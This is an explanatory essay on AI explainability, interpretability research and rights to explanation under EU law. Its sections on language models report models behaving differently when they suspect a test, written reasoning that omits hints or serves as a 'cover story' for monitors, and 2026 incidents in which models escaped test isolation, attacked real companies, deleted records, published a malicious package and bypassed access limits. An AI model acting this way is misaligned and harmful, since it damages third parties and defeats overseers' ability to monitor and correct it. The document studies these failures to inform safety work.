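*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people had to choose between categories. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They did better than people given the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This gain from explanations was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice, and weak studies probably exaggerate what the explanations added.

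The type of explanation made no clear difference in Haag's analysis. That conflicts with an experiment by Chen and colleagues, described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), in which non-experts classified people from tables of facts and from short texts. Their performance improved only when the explanations showed them similar past cases, not when the explanations highlighted the important inputs. Haag's estimate for explanations by example is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, so such explanations may still work for some tasks.

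Explanations may also help more when people learn the right answers, a difference that an overall average can hide. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI, comparing the person and the AI together with whichever was better alone. In experiments that gave explanations but never told participants the right answers, the pair did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When participants got explanations and learned the answers as they went along, the pair did 0.30 better, although the range of plausible values for that figure includes zero.

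This makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations accompany mistakes if they never find out about the mistakes. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Feedback is also slow in many jobs where people want explanations. A parole board may wait years to learn whether a prisoner it released reoffends, and it never learns whether the prisoners it refused would have.

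Explanations can also help more when they make an answer easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. When the maze was hard, people followed wrong advice less often if the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They could check whether a path was blocked, but a loan officer can't check a SHAP value of +5 for debt in the same way, because she doesn't know what the right number would be.

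### Explanations as persuasion

A company may add explanations because it wants people to use its model. The evidence that explanations increase trust is mixed, but somewhat stronger than the evidence that they help people catch errors. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a review of 20 papers, reports that explanations raised trust and reliance in several of them, particularly when people were interpreting images. In others, explanations slowed people down, gave them more to think about or failed to increase trust.

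People's reported trust in a model may not match how closely they follow its predictions. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the formula with two inputs reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the black box with eight, but they didn't follow them any more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment.

More trust in a model is good only if the model is trustworthy. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani studied trust in a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They gave people with expertise in law and criminal justice explanations that closely matched the model's outputs but mentioned other, correlated inputs instead. These people were much more willing to trust the model than those whose explanations mentioned race and gender. Increased trust is therefore not evidence that an explanation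 works well, and a hospital should not accept it from a seller in place of a test of whether people catch the model's wrong predictions.

### Finding faults during development

Developers have time to look at hundreds of cases and can test any suspicion that an explanation raises, which clinicians usually can't do. After heat maps highlighted the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays, for example, researchers could cover the letters and run the networks again. A doctor who believes an unfaithful heat map may treat the wrong disease, while a developer who tests it loses only some time. Disagreement between SHAP and LIME also matters less to developers, because they can test both explanations.

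Ribeiro and his colleagues tested this when they introduced LIME. They trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using features from an existing image network. In the training photographs, the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each picture LIME picked out, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. However, the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures for longer without LIME's explanations, and snow is easy to see.

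Less obvious faults are harder to catch, even with explanations. Adebayo and other colleagues trained networks to rely on misleading cues and reported in 2022 that explanations were much less useful when the person didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, like a slight blur. This is a serious weakness, because a developer who already suspects a particular cue can usually test for it without an explanation.

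Experts also misread explanations. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two explanation tools on a dataset with planted faults, and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools' charts too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The tools were SHAP and an additive model much like an EBM, so being able to read a model directly did not prevent the problem.

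### Do the results count against interpretable models?

The objections about faithfulness apply only to post-hoc explanations. The curves of an explainable boosting machine (EBM) are the calculation itself, so they can't differ from it. No one can hide a rule based on race behind a harmless one without changing the predictions.

The experiments on people count against interpretable models too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used about the simplest model there is, and seeing how it worked made people worse at catching its large errors. A judge or nurse who can see the formula may still miss a bad score. This weakens one common argument for interpretable models, but it isn't a reason to prefer an opaque model that is no more accurate.

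The case for interpretable models is stronger during development. The researchers who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data did so by reading a model's rules, and they had the medical knowledge to see that the pattern was absurd. But the evidence is a handful of successes that people chose to write about, not a controlled comparison. For that, researchers would have to plant faults in a set of models, give some teams an EBM and others a black box with SHAP, and count how many faults each team found.

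The experiments with apartments and X-rays also tested only one kind of mistake, in which the model had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion. On a hospital ward, the information itself is often wrong. If an oxygen sensor slips off a patient's finger, the NEWS2 chart will show 3 points for low oxygen, and a nurse who can see that the patient is breathing comfortably will know which reading to check. With eCARTv5 alone, she would see only a high score. A list of SHAP values might direct her to the same reading if it appeared near the top of the 97 inputs. A hospital could test this by putting false readings into simulated records and comparing how many nurses noticed them with each display.

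## What does opacity cost in advanced language models?

A hospital that distrusts a black-box model can use an interpretable scorecard instead and may lose little accuracy. A company that wants software to write programs or prove theorems has no such alternative, because no interpretable model comes close to doing either. The developer of an advanced language model can release it, restrict who uses it, delay it until people understand it better, or build a more interpretable but weaker model.

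Holding a model back means giving up a lot, because these models can do so much. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. A mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Language models also work as agents that act through software, for example by running commands or filling in web forms, and choose each step after seeing the result of the last. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic has described in most detail, a single agent worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

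Holm defends black boxes that give the best results available, and no transparent system can do what advanced language models do. But her argument assumes that users can calculate the harm of errors, and nobody can list everything an agent with internet access might do wrong.

### What tests can miss

Developers judge a language model mainly by giving it thousands of tasks and checking what it does. But a model that takes a dangerous action in an average of 3 out of 10,000 tasks would still have a one in twenty chance of getting through 10,000 independent tests without taking one. If people then gave it a million tasks a day, it would take about 300 dangerous actions daily.

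Even that calculation holds only if the tests resemble the tasks people will give the model. AlphaFold 2 takes only protein data as input, so biologists at least know what kind of case to sample. A language model can receive any text and be given any set of tools, and testers will not think of every combination that matters.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through extreme scenarios, including one about framing someone for financial crimes, and the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to show how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind, according to a passage quoted by Willison. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Upstox quotes Anthropic as calling this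 a "moderate effect". The company did not think the effect kept testers from finding important problems, because they also had interpretability tools and evidence from pilot use.

A moderate effect is manageable if testers can measure it, but they can do so easily only when the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Some of the evidence about Opus 4.6 comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which reports signs inside the network that the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so.

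### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. The best-known case for its urgency is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that many of the risks of AI follow from opacity. In his view, developers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people, and asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out. They also can't easily prove that it has learned to deceive, so the debate over the danger stays polarised.

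Amodei wants a check like an MRI scan that would very probably detect a wide range of faults in a model, including a tendency to lie. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei thought AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work.

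The main obstacle to interpreting these models is superposition, which Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, describe as an expected result of training a network to represent more things than it has neurons. A layer with 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, called activations, for each piece of text, and a concept can correspond to a direction in that 1,000-dimensional space. Only 1,000 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, since two random directions typically overlap by only 1/√1,000, or about 3 per cent. The network can therefore store many extra concepts with only a little interference between them. But each neuron then takes part in many unrelated concepts, so a person learns little by reading one neuron at a time.

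Sparse autoencoders are one way to separate the concepts. Researchers train a second network to rewrite each set of activations x as a sum

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where the d's are a long list of fixed directions, and nearly all the a's are zero for any given text. Many of the directions turn out to match something a person can name, such as hedging or music that expresses discontent. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They have also traced some short chains of computation. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

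These are real findings about how a model works, and the bridge experiment confirms that the direction affects the output. But the findings cover very little of the model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3 per cent. A scan that finds no concept of deception among 3 per cent of a model's concepts is little reassurance about the rest.

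Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Opus 4.6, produce sentences instead of a list of directions. One copy of the language model turns a set of activations into a short description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations. But training doesn't directly reward the description for being true, and Anthropic warns that descriptions can contain made-up claims.

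Some specialists doubt that this research will achieve what Amodei hopes. In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that a simple formula trained directly on activations had detected harmful requests better than one that used a sparse autoencoder, and gave autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, wrote in May that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, though it could be one useful safeguard among several. The same month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that such a large model probably has no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that researchers should study patterns across the whole network instead of its smallest parts.

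More recent work gives the optimists some support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that single neurons are much easier to describe and predict than most of the field had assumed. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. Even with a description of each neuron, people would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

People can sometimes control a model without understanding it. Seet and colleagues point out that adding a suitable direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour predictably, even if nobody knows how the rest of the computation works. This is useful for suppressing a known fault, but it doesn't help people find unknown ones.

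### Paying for legibility

If people cannot decipher an ordinary network, developers could train one that is easier to decipher. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

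The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance, freezing the removed parts at their average values. What remained is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

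One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit had nine connections. One neuron responded to any opening quotation mark and another recorded which type it was. A later part of the network then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text. In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. It did this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

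Predicting a fault nobody had observed is what people want from interpretability, and few explanations of any model have passed such a test. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and they conclude that nobody will build a frontier model this way. They also explained only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

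Sparse models could still help people understand ordinary ones. In a preliminary test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became more likely to use the other mark. Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse counterpart for one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large share of individual weights could be explained in sparse models, but not in an ordinary one.

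Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, tried a cheaper method. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion weights that can trace each piece of its output to concepts with human-readable names, to parts of the input and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how it works. The company first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion words and word fragments of text with them. It then inserted a layer near the end of the network that expresses the activations in terms of these concepts, plus a remainder that the library doesn't cover. The model's score for each possible next word is

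score = sum over concepts of (strength of the concept × its weight for that word) + remainder

For example, "fever" might get 2.0 points from a concept about infectious disease, 0.5 from one about temperature and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total of 2.8. Unlike a LIME explanation, this sum is the model's own calculation. A developer can also reduce a concept's influence and see what changes.

On average across benchmarks, Steerling-8B performed within about 10 per cent of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ from it in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much interpretability affects performance. A better test is a comparison of otherwise similar models trained with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer made the models slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale, while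 measures of interpretability improved.

Steerling-8B needs much less compute than a weight-sparse model partly because it makes less of the network readable. A person can see that the infectious-disease concept raised the score of "fever", but an ordinary opaque network still determines how strong that concept is. The bird classifiers that estimate wing colour before naming the species have the same limit. Steerling-8B's named concepts enter the final sum, so it is too strong to object, as one forum post does, that the model could learn to look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. But a concept could carry information that its name does not suggest, and the displayed sum would then be exact but misleading.

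Nobody has shown that either method works in models near the frontier. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that another design, which limits a network to combinations from a fixed codebook, has been tested only on fairly small models and a few tasks. Guide Labs expects its concept layer to take up less than 1 per cent of a frontier model's weights, compared with 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's. If the layer's cost really stays fixed as models grow, a large developer could afford to test whether it works at that scale.

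### Reasoning in words and in numbers

Most advanced models already offer one form of legibility that takes little extra effort. They write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. This improves the answer and gives people steps they can read.

A model could instead reason in its own internal numbers. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model to feed its final activations back in as the next input, without turning them into a word. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A list of 4,000 activations stored at 16 bits each has room for 64,000 bits, so it can in principle keep several possible next steps open at once. On logic puzzles that required searching through alternatives, the model was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent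 when it reasoned in words, and it needed fewer than a third as many steps. On school mathematics it scored 34 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in words. Results from such a small model are weak evidence about larger ones, but they show why a developer might be tempted to use this method even though people can't read the steps.

A model's written reasoning is easy to read, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The model does a great deal of computation between one word and the next, and training usually rewards a correct answer whether or not the written reasoning is accurate. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers could identify these omissions because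 they knew about the hints, but in ordinary use nobody would know that the reasoning had left something out.

Mills's anonymous sources say that in unpublished tests, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. But Anthropic has published one detailed case in which a model's written reasoning misled both the company and its monitoring software.

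### The incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts this and says it prompted the company to search its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same three cases and a fourth, which the company had identified in August.

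All four incidents happened during exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real.

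The most worrying behavior came from Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that were checking new packages. One machine leaked login details, which the model used to enter its owner's live database.

In July Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 had written many times that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems.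 During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence after only 1 per cent of its actions.

The researchers then reran the incident from two points with altered evidence. Clues that the internet was real, added just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but made no clear difference to what the model did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live and public stopped every run from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped 90 per cent of runs if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent if the model had taken three turns since reading it.

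Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning but found no definitive one. Newer models show less of it, and the company thinks changes to training are probably responsible. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent. But the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the lower figure may not apply to real systems.

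The four incidents involved only seven runs out of hundreds of millions, but the 80 per cent figure suggests that this was because the situation was rare, and that Mythos 5 behaved badly in it most of the time. Before the incidents, nobody at Anthropic had tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its limits.

Opacity made the incidents hard to explain, but it did not let the models out. Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all of its incidents, and that its newer monitoring software would have blocked them. The company also considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Even with a complete record of every action and every line of written reasoning, Anthropic gave an explanation that it had to withdraw six weeks later. METR, an independent group that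 evaluates AI models, has since begun its own investigation.

The interpretability tools did little to resolve the question. They "weakly suggested" that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state. Anthropic's researchers said they trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than these tools, because they had more experience interpreting that kind of evidence. With 2027 about to begin, the tools are still far from the scan Amodei described. The clearest evidence came from changing what the model saw and watching what it did. This supports Krishnan's view that people can often diagnose an opaque model without looking inside it, though here they knew what to look for only after an incident.

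Readable reasoning also failed as a safeguard in one case. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness. It caught the other incidents but would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that checks actions against independent evidence would be less prone to this error.

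Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reports that Claude also exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

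### Release, restrict or delay

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

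OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The employees and the companies therefore agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether executives will act on it when a competitor is about to release something better.

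Outsiders can't judge who is right, because the models and most of the tests are secret. The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the sources have seen the models, and the companies did not deny in their replies that control is difficult.

The obvious compromise is to restrict access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Outside the company, only some customers could use the model, in a limited trial. Restricting access reduces misuse by outsiders and exposes the model to fewer unforeseen situations, but it does much less about faults in the model itself. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding and data generation, and it considered the danger that a model might alter the results of safety research. The July break-ins happened in tests, before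 all the models involved had been released to the public, which is good evidence for Anthropic's claim that an internal model is not automatically safe. Keeping the strongest models internal also means fewer people can find their faults.

Delaying a model's release avoids these problems only if its developers also stop using it themselves. They must also learn something during the delay for it to be worth the lost benefits. Amodei argued in 2025 that a lead of one or two years over China could leave enough time for interpretability research. But he also expected a reliable scan for advanced models to take 5 to 10 years to develop. On that estimate, a company that paused for a year at the end of 2026 would still have to decide whether to release its model without a reliable scan.

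## What explanation is owed to people affected by a decision?

The danger from advanced language models falls mostly on the public. A bank, a parole board or a hospital also has to answer to each person it makes a decision about, and it may owe that person more than an accurate model. Suppose a bank's old scorecard wrongly refused 3,000 of every 100,000 applicants, and its new opaque model wrongly refuses 2,000. The change is good for applicants as a group, but each of the 2,000 still has a complaint that the bank can't answer by quoting its error rate.

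The explanation a person needs depends on what they want to do with it. A loan applicant who suspects a mistake needs to know what information the bank used, so that she can show, for example, that she has paid off a loan it still has on file. If the information is right and she wants to be approved next year, she needs to know what would have to change. If she thinks the rule is unfair, she needs to know what it is and who is responsible for it. A prisoner whose score depends on his age at first arrest can't change that age, but he can still object to the parole board using it.

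### Vredenburgh's argument

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks people have a moral right to an explanation. In *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021), she describes a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. She compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever naming the charge. He can't contest the charge, and he couldn't have avoided it by behaving differently.

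Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a burden nobody could reasonably reject. She calls the interest here informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes corrected. These abilities support one another, since it makes little sense to spend three years qualifying for a job if an error that nobody will correct can rule you out.

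She limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, employers and lenders, so it doesn't cover film recommendations. Where it applies, decision-makers would have to explain how the rule they used led to the result and what justifies using such a rule. People could also get free help from experts, who would explain how the system treats the population as a whole.

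Taylor (2023) objects in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want for these purposes may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead, for example by comparing a bank's error rates between groups. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

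Taylor's objection is serious for a model that combines hundreds of inputs, because there may be no rule short enough to state. Her alternative would also have caught some of the worst known failures, such as the American hospital score that predicted costs instead of illness. But it protects groups better than individuals. A bank could have a low error rate in every group and still refuse one woman because of a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name. Outcome statistics would not reveal that mistake, but she would notice it as soon as she saw the debt. Taylor's objection is therefore stronger against requiring a full account of the model than against telling people which facts about them mattered.

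### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change in her data would have changed the decision. A bank can find such an explanation without understanding how its model works.

Suppose an applicant has an income of £27,000 and debts of £9,000. The model puts her risk of default at 12 per cent, and the bank accepts anyone at 10 per cent or below. The bank runs the model again on altered copies of her application:

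| Income | Debt | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £27,000 | £9,000 | 12.0% | Refuse |
| £29,000 | £9,000 | 10.7% | Refuse |
| £30,000 | £9,000 | 9.9% | Accept |
| £27,000 | £8,000 | 10.4% | Refuse |
| £27,000 | £7,500 | 9.8% | Accept |

The bank can truthfully tell her that with £3,000 more income she would have got the loan. It could also tell her that £1,500 less debt would have been enough. To choose between them, Wachter and her colleagues look for the smallest change, measured against how much each input usually varies:

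distance = (change in income ÷ typical spread of incomes) + (change in debt ÷ typical spread of debts)

If the typical spread is £10,000 for incomes and £3,000 for debts, the extra income has a distance of 0.3 and the smaller debt a distance of 0.5. The bank would report the income because its distance is smaller. But the applicant might find it much easier to pay off £1,500 than to get a raise, so it would be better to tell her about both options.

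Unlike LIME's approximations, each of these statements is exactly true of the model, because the bank has run the model on that case. But the statements may still be poor advice. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that a person may not be able to change one input without changing others. If the applicant changes jobs to earn the extra £3,000, and the model also counts years in the current job, the bank may refuse her again. The bank may also have retrained the model by then.

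Counterfactual explanations are less useful for judging whether a decision was fair. A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, even if a different postcode would also have done so, and the bank chooses which explanation to send. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs somebody to test the model on many cases.

### Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

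A loan officer can't list the events in her brain that led her to refuse a loan, and her stated reasons may be wrong. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choices by the stockings' quality, and none mentioned position.

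In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that people apply a double standard, demanding too much of algorithms, possibly because they overestimate how transparent humans can be. Research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, which Young (2022) describes, supports this by suggesting that people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. Zerilli and colleagues still want algorithms to be explainable, but they think an explanation should resemble the reasons people give one another, without going into the inner workings of the software.

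Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the double standard argument from two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want the AI to be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, and the second premise does look doubtful, because the AI and the human might both be too opaque. Vredenburgh's right to explanation avoids the charge of a double standard, since it applies to a human bureaucracy as much as to a neural network.

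Models are in some ways easier to question than people, which weakens the common reply that people can be questioned. A regulator can change "female" to "male" on 10,000 applications and run them all again, which no one can do with a loan officer. But institutions ask people for reasons only partly to find out what caused a decision. They also use those reasons to hold people to a standard. When a judge gives bad reasons for a sentence, an appeal court can overturn it, even if nobody ever learns what really moved the judge. By giving reasons, the judge also commits to a standard that other people can hold her to in the next case, whereas a heat map or a list of SHAP values doesn't commit anyone to a standard.

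People can also be held liable. An officer who lies about why she refused a loan can lose her job. A bank remains responsible for what its software does, so automation need not remove liability, but it can make it less clear who is liable. In Washington, the school system had the power to fire teachers, but an outside firm had built the model, and the teachers couldn't get an explanation from either.

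An algorithm can also repeat the same error across many lenders. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms, and repeated error seems a good candidate. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only about one sound applicant in 8,000. If they use the same score, all three will refuse one in 20. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary decisions become a distinct moral problem when they shut the same people out of many opportunities. But scale is mainly a reason to inspect the model thoroughly, and correcting it once corrects it everywhere. Scale doesn't show that each applicant needs a longer explanation than a loan officer would give.

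### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deliberately treats automated decisions differently from human ones. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can make them if a contract requires it, the law authorises it, or the person consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

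The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what that phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. It claimed that any further information was a trade secret.

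The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. However complex the calculation, the company had to explain why the result behind the refusal differed from the one it had sent her. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

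Under this ruling, the explanation a customer needs is different from an interpretable model in Rudin's sense. A company that used a published formula could still break the law by sending CK the formula without explaining it, while one that used an opaque network might comply by running it on altered versions of her data and telling her how the result changed. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally let companies refuse a request to protect trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person should see.

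The right has a large gap, because a decision isn't solely automated if a person really makes it. The court narrowed this gap in 2023. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or refuse a customer.

The EU's AI Act would give people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, in fields such as credit, hiring, education and public benefits. "Main elements" is vague. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

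Two other articles concern the organisations that use high-risk AI, not the people it affects. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover their accuracy and known risks. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that human overseers can understand a system's limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments in which clinicians followed a biased model despite its heat maps suggest that this will be hard.

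Not all of these articles apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. Read literally, these provisions could leave almost nobody able to use Article 86 before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

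### Secrecy in an American sentence

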